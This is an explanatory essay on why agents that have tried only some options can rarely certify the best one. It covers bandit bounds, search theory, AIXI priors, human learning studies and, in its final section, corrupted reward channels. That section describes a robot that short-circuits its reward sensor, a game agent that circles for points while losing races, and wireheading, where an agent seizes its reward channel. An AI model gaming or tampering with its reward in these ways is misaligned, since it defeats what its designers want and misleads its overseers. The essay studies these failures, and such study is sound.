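Suppose the agent wants to name the best option with at least 95% reliability, whatever the options are worth. Imagine two worlds in which A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.4. The best option is A in the first world, where C is worth 0.3, but C in the second, where it is worth 0.9.

An agent that never tries C draws only from A and B, which behave identically in both worlds, so it must answer "A" with the same probability p in each. To be reliable in both worlds, it would need p to be at least 0.95 in the first and at most 0.05 in the second, which is impossible. It gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin between A and C, which makes it wrong half the time in either world.

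More trials of A and B would not help, nor would better analysis of them. But the proof works only if both worlds are possible. An agent that knew for some other reason that C couldn't be worth more than 0.6 could rule it out without trying it. An agent that only thinks the second world is unlikely can reasonably choose A, but it hasn't certified A.

### How many trials would be enough?

Kaufmann and colleagues prove an inequality that turns this argument into a count. Take any two worlds and any event that depends only on the agent's record and its own random choices, such as its answering "A". Then:

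Σ E[Nₐ] × KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ d(p, p′)

On the left, E[Nₐ] is the average number of times the agent tries option a in the first world. KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly one trial of that option favours, on average, the first world over the second. It is zero if the option behaves identically in both. The sum runs over all the options. On the right, p and p′ are the probabilities of the event in the two worlds, and d(p, p′) = p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) measures how far apart they are. The inequality holds as long as the agent is certain to stop eventually and no result is possible in one world but impossible in the other.

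In the example, only the term for C contributes to the left side, however often the agent tries A and B. An agent with 95% reliability has p of at least 0.95 and p′ of at most 0.05, so the right side is at least 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. For an agent that never tries C, the left side is zero and the inequality fails, so that agent cannot be 95% reliable.

The same formula gives a minimum number of trials. Suppose each trial pays either 1 or 0, so that an option's worth is its chance of paying 1. The agent must be able to tell the C it actually faces from a C worth just over 0.6:

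| What C is worth | Fewest trials of C needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 14 |
| 0.5 | about 130 |
| 0.59 | about 12,800 |

Ruling out an option that is nearly as good as A takes thousands of trials. An agent could reasonably settle for a weaker claim, such as that A is within 0.05 of the best, but it would still have to try C to establish that.

### What structure buys

So far C could have been worth anything. Suppose instead that A and B are painkillers, and C is taking them together. If their benefits add, C is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the agent can certify that C is the best of the three without trying it.

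But drugs can interfere with each other. If the combination loses 0.7 this way, C is worth only 0.3 and A is the best. Testing each drug separately would give the same results whether or not they interfere, so the agent's trials provide no evidence that the benefits add. The certificate for C is only as reliable as the assumption that they do, and the agent needs other evidence for that assumption, such as knowledge of how the two drugs work in the body.

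The agent may not need to assume so much. C beats A as long as the combination loses less than 0.4. If a pharmacologist can establish that the combination never loses more than 0.2, C is worth at least 0.8, and the agent can choose it without knowing the exact figure.

An agent can rule out whole ranges of untried options if it makes assumptions about how reward varies across them. Suppose a shop earns £80 a day when it charges £4 for a sandwich, £100 at £5 and £90 at £6, with no chance involved. If profit rises to a single peak and then falls, every price below £4 earns at most £80 and every price above £6 earns at most £90, so the shop knows the best price is between £4 and £6 without trying the prices outside that range. But if a second group of customers would buy a £20 sandwich as a luxury, there may be another peak that the shop has wrongly ruled out. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in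 *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, cite a 1991 result by Aghion and colleagues that a monopolist needs strong assumptions of this kind to be sure of eventually learning everything relevant about demand, even when demand involves no chance.

An agent can act on a false assumption without discovering that it is false. In the painkiller example, the agent expects 1.0 from C and gets 0.3. But if scores vary with luck and the agent never questions that benefits add, it can conclude that its early scores for A and B were flukes. Suppose it tried A and B once each and then takes C many times. If it fits its assumption to the whole record by least squares, its estimates approach 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, which add up to the 0.3 it keeps getting from C. C still looks better than A, so the agent keeps taking C, although A is worth twice as much. One more trial of A with a score of 0.6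 would put A ahead, but the agent sees no reason to try A again.

In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove that an agent with a wrong model, learning from data that its own choices produce, can settle in the long run only on a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Roughly, this is a choice that looks best under the beliefs that fit its results as well as the agent's model allows. The agent may therefore forecast the results of C accurately but choose C for a false reason.

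### Trying a random sample

An agent that has too many options to try and knows nothing about how they are related can aim to find one of the best instead of the very best. Suppose it tries 59 of a city's 10,000 restaurants, each drawn independently at random. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the top 5%, so the chance that all 59 miss is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. The agent can therefore be about 95% confident that the best restaurant it tried is in the city's top 5%.

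The agent would need the same 59 draws in a city with ten million restaurants, and it doesn't have to assume anything about how their scores are spread. It would need 299 draws to find a restaurant in the top 1% with the same confidence.

If the winner is in the top 5% of 10,000 restaurants, up to 499 others may still be better, and one of them may be far better. If the agent didn't draw restaurant C, the sample doesn't show that C is worse than the winner. Applying the 95% figure to C would repeat the mistake of the officials who convicted Ryan because most of the prisoners were guilty. The calculation also holds only if one visit reveals what a restaurant is worth. If meals vary from night to night, the highest of the 59 scores may belong to an average restaurant that the agent visited on a good night.

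The certificate requires the agent to draw independently and at random from all the options. If it tries only restaurants within walking distance of home and all the best ones are across the river, it has no chance of finding one, whether it tries 59 or 5,900. If all 59 restaurants are branches of one chain that serves the same food everywhere, the agent has in effect made one draw, with a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. Following friends' recommendations might work better than drawing at random, but the agent could no longer calculate how confident to be. Most agents choose what to try because they expect to like it, so few can use this certificate for the options they have already experienced.

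### When it makes sense to stop looking

Trying options takes time and money, so even an agent that could try everything often shouldn't. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora facing closed boxes. Each contains a reward she can't see, although she knows the odds. She pays a fee to open each box, and when she stops, she keeps the best reward she has found.

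Weitzman proves that the searcher should give each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box with that reward to fall back on. She should open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward she has found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Suppose an agent already has a reward A of 0.6 and can open a box C, which costs 0.125 to open and is equally likely to contain any reward from 0 to 1. C beats A with probability 0.4, and by 0.2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from opening it is 0.08, which is less than the fee. C's reservation price is the reward in hand at which the expected gain from opening C equals the fee. This is 0.5, because C beats 0.5 half the time, by an average of 0.25. The agent should stop because A is above this price.

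Adding that A is the best option would be wrong, because there is a two-in-five chance that C is better. If the fee fell to 0.05, the agent should open the box, even though the reward inside would be the same, so stopping can be the right decision without being evidence about what is in the box.

Weitzman's example shows that the best option to try first can be one that is worth less on its own. A firm is considering two new technologies and will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one year, and will save the firm either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10%, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. But the firm should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega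 fails, the firm can still turn to alpha, so it doesn't matter how badly omega fails. If omega succeeds, the firm can save the cost of developing alpha.

The rule assumes that Pandora learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices remain optimal for many searchers who are still learning what the options are like. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, instead lets the searcher take a box without opening it. Suppose C is equally likely to contain anything from 0.4 to 1, and opening it still reduces the payoff by 0.125. Opening C and then keeping the better of A and C is worth about 0.61 on average, while taking C unopened is worth 0.7. The agent should therefore choose C, which it has never tried, over A, which it has, even though C has one chance in three of being worse.

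In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a catastrophic accident while investigating an option, which wipes out every reward and ends the search. Suppose opening the original box is free but carries this risk. Without an accident, the agent can expect 0.68, its 0.6 plus the gain of 0.08. With a 12% chance of an accident, its expectation falls to just under 0.6, so it should leave the box closed. The agent needs to know that 12% before it opens the box, because an accident would end its search and it therefore can't estimate the risk from its own past accidents.

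### Experimenters who settle on the worse option

In Weitzman's Pandora problem, the agent learns exactly what a box contains by opening it. But when results depend on luck, an agent can try the better option, get poor results by chance and never choose it again.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the bandit problem to a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price. The seller wants to maximize total profit, with later profits counting for less. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even if he experiments optimally. He can therefore settle permanently on the worse price. Loginova and Taylor explain that experimenting has an opportunity cost, because each customer offered a trial price could have been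 offered the one that currently looks best.

For example, suppose A always gives a reward of 0.6. C gives 1 or 0 on each trial, and the agent thinks it equally likely that C's probability of giving 1 is 0.9 or 0.3. The agent multiplies the value of rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Trying C once sacrifices no expected reward, because C's expected reward is also 0.6, and the trial may provide useful information. But suppose C gives 0 twice in a row. The agent now assigns only a 2% probability to C being the better kind, so another trial has an expected reward of 0.31, which is 0.29 less than A. Even if that trial revealed which kind C is, the expected later benefit would be only about 0.05. The agent should go back to A, and since choosing A gives it no information about C, it will never have a reason to try C again.

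If C is the good kind, it still fails twice in a row one time in a hundred. So at least one in a hundred agents that follow the best policy will abandon an option with an expected reward of 0.9 for one with an expected reward of 0.6. A more patient agent would test C for longer and make this mistake less often.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, reach a similar result for a much wider class of problems. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning only in some cases. An agent therefore can't treat the stability of its beliefs as a sign that they are correct.

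An agent can also try an option forever and learn nothing from it. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so she can't learn from sales at that price which one is true. If she is two-thirds confident in the second formula and sets the price that maximises her expected revenue from the next customer, she will charge exactly 1. After a million customers she will still be two-thirds confident. She earns 0.5 per customer on average, although the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

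Harrison and colleagues call her strategy myopic because it ignores what she could learn from a price. They show that it can lead sellers with other starting beliefs to the same uninformative price. A seller who charges only prices at which the two formulas differ by at least a fixed amount learns exponentially fast which one is true. They also describe two modified versions of the myopic strategy that keep total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Those guarantees assume that one of the two formulas is correct.

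### Beliefs that stop an agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the wrong starting beliefs can stop an agent from exploring at all. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

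AIXI can start with a bias that it can never correct, even though it rules out none of these environments in advance. Leike and Hutter construct an example, which they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always choosing A, there is a "hell" world that behaves just like the ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The dogmatic prior makes the hell world much more probable than the ordinary one.

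Suppose the hell world is ten times as probable as the ordinary world, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent then gives the hell world a probability of 10/11. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in the hell world and at most 1 in the ordinary world, so deviating is worth at most about 0.09. Choosing A is worth 0.6, so the agent chooses A. Both worlds predict the same result after A, so the odds stay at ten to one and the agent chooses A again at every later step. It would do so even if A were worth only 0.1 and C were worth 0.9.

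By making the hell world still more probable in the agent's prior, Leike and Hutter can trap the agent on any bandit arm whose average reward is above zero. Another such prior makes AIXI predict only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. In the long run, AIXI still learns to forecast accurately the rewards it will get if it carries on as it is. But it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, so its growing record of correct forecasts is no evidence that the threat was real.

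These results also apply to other Bayesian learners if someone can choose their prior probabilities freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to collections of environments that don't include the agent's average of them, and reaches the same conclusion. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It can't be deterred by the prospect of endless punishment, and it learns to predict sequences well. Another is a Bayesian agent that can recover from every mistake and looks further and further ahead, which does well in the long run.

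Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic priors they construct as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. An agent that starts with a bad prior can't discover that it is bad by following it. One remedy is to make the agent explore whatever it believes. BayesExp, an agent they discuss, explores enough for its average performance to approach the best achievable from its current situation. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

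### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically.

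The proof begins with another pair of worlds. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a hundred times and then never again, though it has endless opportunities. A second possible world matches the real one so far, but there the hundred-and-first attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell from its record which world it is in. In the second world, it falls short of the best available reward at every opportunity, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying every course of action forever.

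One of the options an agent can try may destroy it. If every attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and less than a one in twenty thousand chance of surviving a thousand. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can find no way to destroy itself has presumably lost most of its abilities.

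The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). A weaker form of the theorem covers agents like BayesExp, which have to approach the best performance only on average. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can undo every mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts when the player loses, but surgeons and pilots can make mistakes that they can't undo.

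One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and was right not to try, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and would never find out.

Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that reasons in much the same way. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. The agent should try the risky action on the first step, because that plan has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop, even though the risky action might start giving rewards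 at step 101.

As an alternative to reckless exploration, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee. It uses its own judgement to earn reward but lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions when it explores. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. The mentor doesn't have to be near-optimal for this guarantee to hold, but while the agent is learning, it is only as safe as the mentor's choices. They also discuss earlier work by Kosoy, in simpler environments, on an agent that takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same situation, so it would never try C unless its mentor tried it first. That agent achieves finite regret if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

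## How well do people choose when they have tried only some options?

Cohen's agent can let a mentor explore for it, but most people have to explore for themselves. A commuter who wants to know whether another route is faster has to try it and risk being late for work. She can take a slower route for years because nothing makes her compare it with another.

### Commuters who had to find another route

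On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after the strike. They compared commuters who left their usual route during the strike with those who didn't.

Of these commuters, 6,946 had travelled between the same two stations every working morning before the strike. Those who left their usual route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be using different stations a week after normal service resumed. In a shorter article, *The upside of London Tube strikes*, Larcom and colleagues (2015) say around one in 20 stuck with their new routes. The records end that week, so they don't show how many kept the new route for good.

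The new routes had been available all along. These commuters stayed on one after their old station reopened, which showed that they preferred it and that their old route had not been their best option. Before the strike, an observer might have assumed from their regular route that they had already found the best way to work.

Two days is probably too short to form a new habit, and some commuters seem to have compared the routes deliberately. One had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf but started from Elverson Road during the strike. This commuter then alternated between the two stations for a while before settling on Elverson Road.

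The 5.4-point estimate may be too high, because people with a good alternative nearby were more likely to leave their usual route during the strike. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared people whose usual first or last station had closed with everyone else, the difference was 2.6 points. But "everyone else" included people who had to reroute because a connecting station had closed, so 2.6 points probably understates the effect.

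The Tube map may explain why people had missed better routes. It distorts distances so much that the trip from Covent Garden to Leicester Square looks worth a train ride, although the stations are only 260 metres apart. In most comparisons, the strike changed behaviour more where the map was more distorted. People who had been using slow lines also seemed more likely to switch.

Commuters who had left their usual route saved, on average, about 20 seconds more on a 32-minute trip than the others. If all of that saving came from the one in 20 who switched, each of them gained six to seven minutes. Larcom and colleagues valued the average saving, 40 seconds a day for four years, at about £380. By Weitzman's rule for when to stop searching, a commuter who expected to save that much should have tried another route unless trying it for a day would cost her more than £380. They found a cost that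 high implausible, and in the version published in 2017 they conclude that search costs alone are unlikely to explain why commuters had not tried other routes.

That calculation assumes that commuters expected the saving that the strike revealed. Someone who thought her route was already the fastest would have seen no reason to try another. The trips of people who experimented took 4.5 minutes longer on average during the strike, and most of them gained nothing lasting because they then went back to their old routes. Even those who kept their new route had shown only that it was better than the old one, and a third route that they never tried may have been better still.

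### Why bad first impressions last

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this remark. They argue that people and organisations can look averse to risk and change simply because of how they learn.

Suppose 100 office workers try a new café. Each meal there is equally likely to score 8 or 2, so the average score is 5. Meals at the office canteen always score 4. Each worker goes back to the café only if their own meals there have averaged above 4.

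After one visit, 50 workers score the café at 8 and 50 score it at 2. The average score is 5, which is correct. The 50 who liked it return, and half of them get a bad meal, which lowers each of those workers' own average to 5. The 50 who disliked it eat in the canteen instead.

| Average score for the café | Workers who liked the first meal | Workers who disliked it | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first visit | 8 | 2 | 5 |
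| After the second round | 6.5 | 2 | 4.25 |

The workers who overestimated the café have started to correct their mistake. The half who underestimated it have learned nothing more about it and will keep eating in the canteen, although the café is better. The office as a whole now underrates the café, even though nobody misjudged a meal and the first scores were accurate on average.

If the café had served a meal worth 5 every time, all 100 workers would have returned. It loses half of them only because its meals vary. These workers are only following their own averages, though an observer might conclude that they dislike risk.

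In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to people who sample options they think are worse less often, but don't avoid them completely. Suppose a worker who liked the first meal returns nine times and one who disliked it returns once. On average, the first will rate the café (8 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 5.3, and the second will rate it (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. The average of the two ratings is 4.4, which is still below the café's true average of 5.

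Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the same idea to impressions of other people. Suppose a new colleague has a bad day and is rude to you. If you can avoid him, you may never find out that he is usually pleasant, but if you share an office, you'll probably find out within a week.

These results show what a certain way of learning produces, but not how much of people's actual caution comes from it. A worker who avoids the café may dislike unpredictable meals. One way to tell is to show her what she would have scored on the days she stayed away. If she goes back, she was missing information, but if she still prefers the canteen, she may dislike the risk.

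### Learning the wrong rule

People can also stop exploring too soon when luck plays no part. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) used computer simulations and experiments to study what they call learning traps. In the task, as described in slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), people repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a package that is both blue and square loses them 1 point, opening any other package earns them 1 point, and leaving a package closed earns nothing.

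Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round, with equal numbers of each combination. Someone opens a blue square, loses a point and decides that blue packages are bad. She then leaves all the blue ones closed, including the round ones, which would have earned her a point each. Opening only red packages earns her 2 points for every four packages she sees, whereas opening everything except blue squares would earn her 3. Every red package gives her the points she expects, so she never discovers that her rule is wrong about the round blue ones.

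When people saw results only for the packages they opened, most of them chose as if only one feature mattered. When they also saw what the closed packages would have paid, most took both features into account. So people could learn the rule, but they missed the evidence they needed when they left packages closed. Rich and Gureckis found that people still made this mistake when the experimenters made changes that should have helped them avoid it.

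*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies with a similar task, in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true rule better. Their exploring can also lead to greater losses along the way. Whether the learning is worth those losses depends on how many choices remain, and children usually have more left than adults.

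### Shoppers who stop looking

*Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket* (Riefer, Prior and colleagues, 2017) examined several years of purchase records from more than 280,000 shoppers and found that the longer people had stayed with a product, the less likely they were to try another. In experiments with money, by contrast, people tend to explore more when they are less sure how the alternatives compare. From those experiments, we might expect a shopper who has bought the same coffee for a year to become more likely to try another brand, because she knows little about what the others are like now.

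Riefer and colleagues suggest that people's preferences adjust to fit what they buy. If so, a shopper who keeps buying one coffee comes to like it more, and so becomes less and less interested in trying others.

But long runs of purchases can produce the same pattern without any change in preferences. Suppose a shopper with fixed preferences switches away from brands she loves 10% of the time and from brands she finds ordinary 50% of the time, and starts equally often with each kind. After her first purchase of a brand, she has a 30% chance of switching on average. After five repeat purchases in a row, the chance is only about 12%, because few of her runs with ordinary brands last that long.

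Differences between shoppers could have a similar effect, because people who rarely switch will account for most of the long runs. According to a University College London release carried by Neuroscience News, each person explored at a remarkably stable rate across six very different products, and the trends appeared within that stability. This makes differences between people a less likely explanation, but a shopper's tastes may follow her purchases, or she may just stay longer with what she already liked. Purchase records can't easily distinguish these two possibilities, so psychologists have tried to do so with experiments.

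### Do people like something more because they chose it?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some items, choose between two that they valued about equally, and then rate the items again. According to Sharot and colleagues (2010), people now rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. Many of them explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good painting can ease this discomfort by deciding that the painting wasn't so good.

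Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, because first rankings contain mistakes and a later choice helps to reveal them.

Suppose 100 people all rank one print 7th and another 9th. This ranking is right for 70 of them, but the other 30 carelessly swapped the two prints. Everyone then chooses the print they truly prefer and ranks the prints again, this time correctly. The 70 don't move either print. For each of the 30, the chosen print rises two places and the rejected one falls two, a spread of 4. The average spread across all 100 people is 1.2, although nobody's preferences have changed.

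Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, as in the usual design. The other half chose only after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected either ranking. The average spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference chance could easily produce. Researchers using the usual design would have taken the whole 2.20 as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

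Those students knew they would receive only one of the many prints they chose, so they may have felt little need to justify any one choice. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which is weak evidence that choosing itself had some effect.

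Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the general theorem in Chen and Risen's paper is wrong as stated, though a version of it holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and they showed spreading in people who had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it.

Since then, researchers have used designs that remove this problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. So choosing seems to change how people rate things, but we can't tell by how much from a positive spread in the original design.

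Experimenters can also avoid the problem by misleading people about what they chose. Some ask participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then hand them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. If a participant later prefers that face, her original choice can't have revealed the preference, because she chose the other face. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used this kind of deception and concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

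However, choosing an option may not be enough to make people prefer it later. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had 840 people in Britain choose between lotteries for real money. In the first round, each target lottery appeared beside another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the experimenters could decide at random whether people would choose the target or reject it. In the second round, people chose between the target and a lottery they hadn't seen. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

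This result is compatible with the 43 studies. People may want to play down the merits of a print they rejected if they liked it almost as much as the other, but they have no need to justify turning down an obviously worse lottery. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* also says that spreading is greatest when choices are difficult. That pattern alone can't confirm the explanation, because people are more likely to have misranked two prints that they like about equally, so the statistical effect would also be greatest for difficult choices.

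If an agent is like the people in these studies, its scores after a close choice are poor evidence that it chose well. Suppose it scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.58, chooses A, and then scores them at 0.65 and 0.53. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.12, but some of that growth may come from having chosen A, and some from errors in the first scores. To find out which is better, the agent should try both again before it commits to one, or ask someone who hasn't had to choose between them.

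### Asking someone who has been there

People who haven't tried an option can learn about it from someone who has. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked whether one stranger's report would predict people's enjoyment better than their own imagination. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it, using only the man's photograph and profile or only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. The researchers then gave each woman the information she hadn't seen, so that all of them had the same information before the date.

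The women who had relied on another woman's report predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The analysis covers 25 women, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to use. A second experiment, with 88 students who were about to hear a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Most participants and independent judges had expected information about the event itself to lead to better predictions. According to Time, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how wrong these had been.

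Gilbert, who led the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that knowing how much somebody else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. That claim is much broader than 25 speed dates can support. Each woman's adviser was a fellow student, much like herself, who had already spent five minutes with the same man. A report on parachuting from someone who loves heights would be less useful to a person who is afraid of them.

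The design also kept the two kinds of information separate. Walsh and Ayton (2009) point out that the improvement came when people knew only how others had felt, without the information they would need to imagine the event. Outside the laboratory, people usually have both kinds, and someone who trusts her own imagination more may ignore the report.

Reports can also mislead if they come only from people who stayed with an option, as in a survey of skilled violinists, or only from people who left it. After the second round, the café's regulars would give it an average score of 6.5, while the workers who went back to the canteen would give it 2. For bigger decisions, such as having children, the experience may also have changed what the person values.

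A newcomer to the office would do better to ask everyone who has ever tried the café how they scored their first meal. Those scores average 5, which is what the café is worth. She could trust that average as long as the people who tried the café have tastes like hers and didn't go because they already expected to like it.

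## Can a learning agent detect that its own reward signal is wrong?

The newcomer can learn from her colleagues' scores because each of them knew how much they had enjoyed the meal. A reinforcement learner may not know how well it did, because its only record is the reward it received, and that can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. Its designers wanted a clean house, so this reward is false. The question is whether the robot could work that out.

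Other faults have the same structure. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. An agent might also take control of the channel that delivers its reward, which researchers call wireheading. Reinforcement learning theory usually places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. But as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a real program's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that computer is part of the world the program acts in.

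These errors are harder to deal with than ordinary noise because the shower gives the same false reading every time. If a sensor reads a little high on some days and a little low on others, its errors cancel out over many readings.

### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Everitt and colleagues start from the usual model, with states, actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and add a corruption function. Let T(s) be the true reward in state s, and O(s) the reward the agent observes there. Then:

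O(s) = C_s(T(s))

C_s is the corruption function for state s. It leaves the reward unchanged in a sound state and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The full model is called a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. The agent always knows which state it is in and sees O, but never T. The researchers measure its regret as the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.

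### The mirror world

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0.8. Here are two worlds that fit those readings:

| | Sensor reading | True reward in the first world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first world, the shower reading is false and the baking reading is correct, while in the mirror world the reverse is true. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it will behave the same way in both.

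If the agent bakes for 100 steps, it earns 80 in the first world, which is the best it can do there. In the mirror world it earns 20 when it could have earned 100, so its regret is 80. If it stands in the shower for all 100 steps, its regret is 80 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. Splitting its time evenly gives a regret of 40 in each world, and no policy can get below 40 in both.

The proof works for any world. Take one with true reward T and corruption function C, and build its mirror by setting:

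T⁻(s) = 1 − T(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror is C⁻_s(1 − T(s)) = C_s(T(s)) = O(s), the same as in the original. Suppose a policy earns an average total of G over t steps in the original world. It earns t − G in the mirror, because the two true rewards for each step add up to 1. Let M be the most any policy could earn in the original world, and m the least. The most any policy could earn in the mirror is then t − m. So the policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

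These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the largest regret any policy could have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is greatest gives the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy can have.

Trying every state doesn't help, because a world and its mirror give the same readings in every state. In the bandit problem, an agent could tell two worlds apart by trying the option it had missed. The robot in the example has already tried both of its options, and it can't learn which reading is false by visiting them more often.

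The theorem does depend on the strong assumption that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. As Everitt and colleagues note, this leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. For example, if every sensor in the original world is accurate, every sensor in the mirror world reads 1 − r when the true reward is r. Few sensors fail in that way. A designer who knows something about how sensors fail can rule out some mirror worlds, though the robot cannot learn this from its rewards.

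### What if only a few states are corrupt?

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that designers may have made some other states safe. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and where high rewards are common.

They then consider two agents that use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about which world they are in. The first maximises the observed reward it expects, so it will go to the shower if the shower gives the highest reading. The second tries to maximise true reward and treats the readings only as evidence of it. If it had reason to think the shower's reading was false, it would stay away.

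Both agents can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten risky states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The second agent visits them all and, if it thinks corruption is unlikely, settles in the state that reads 1. But it would see the same readings if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 were worth 1. In that case, the agent would lose 0.9 at every step. With n risky states, the loss is 1 − 1/n per step.

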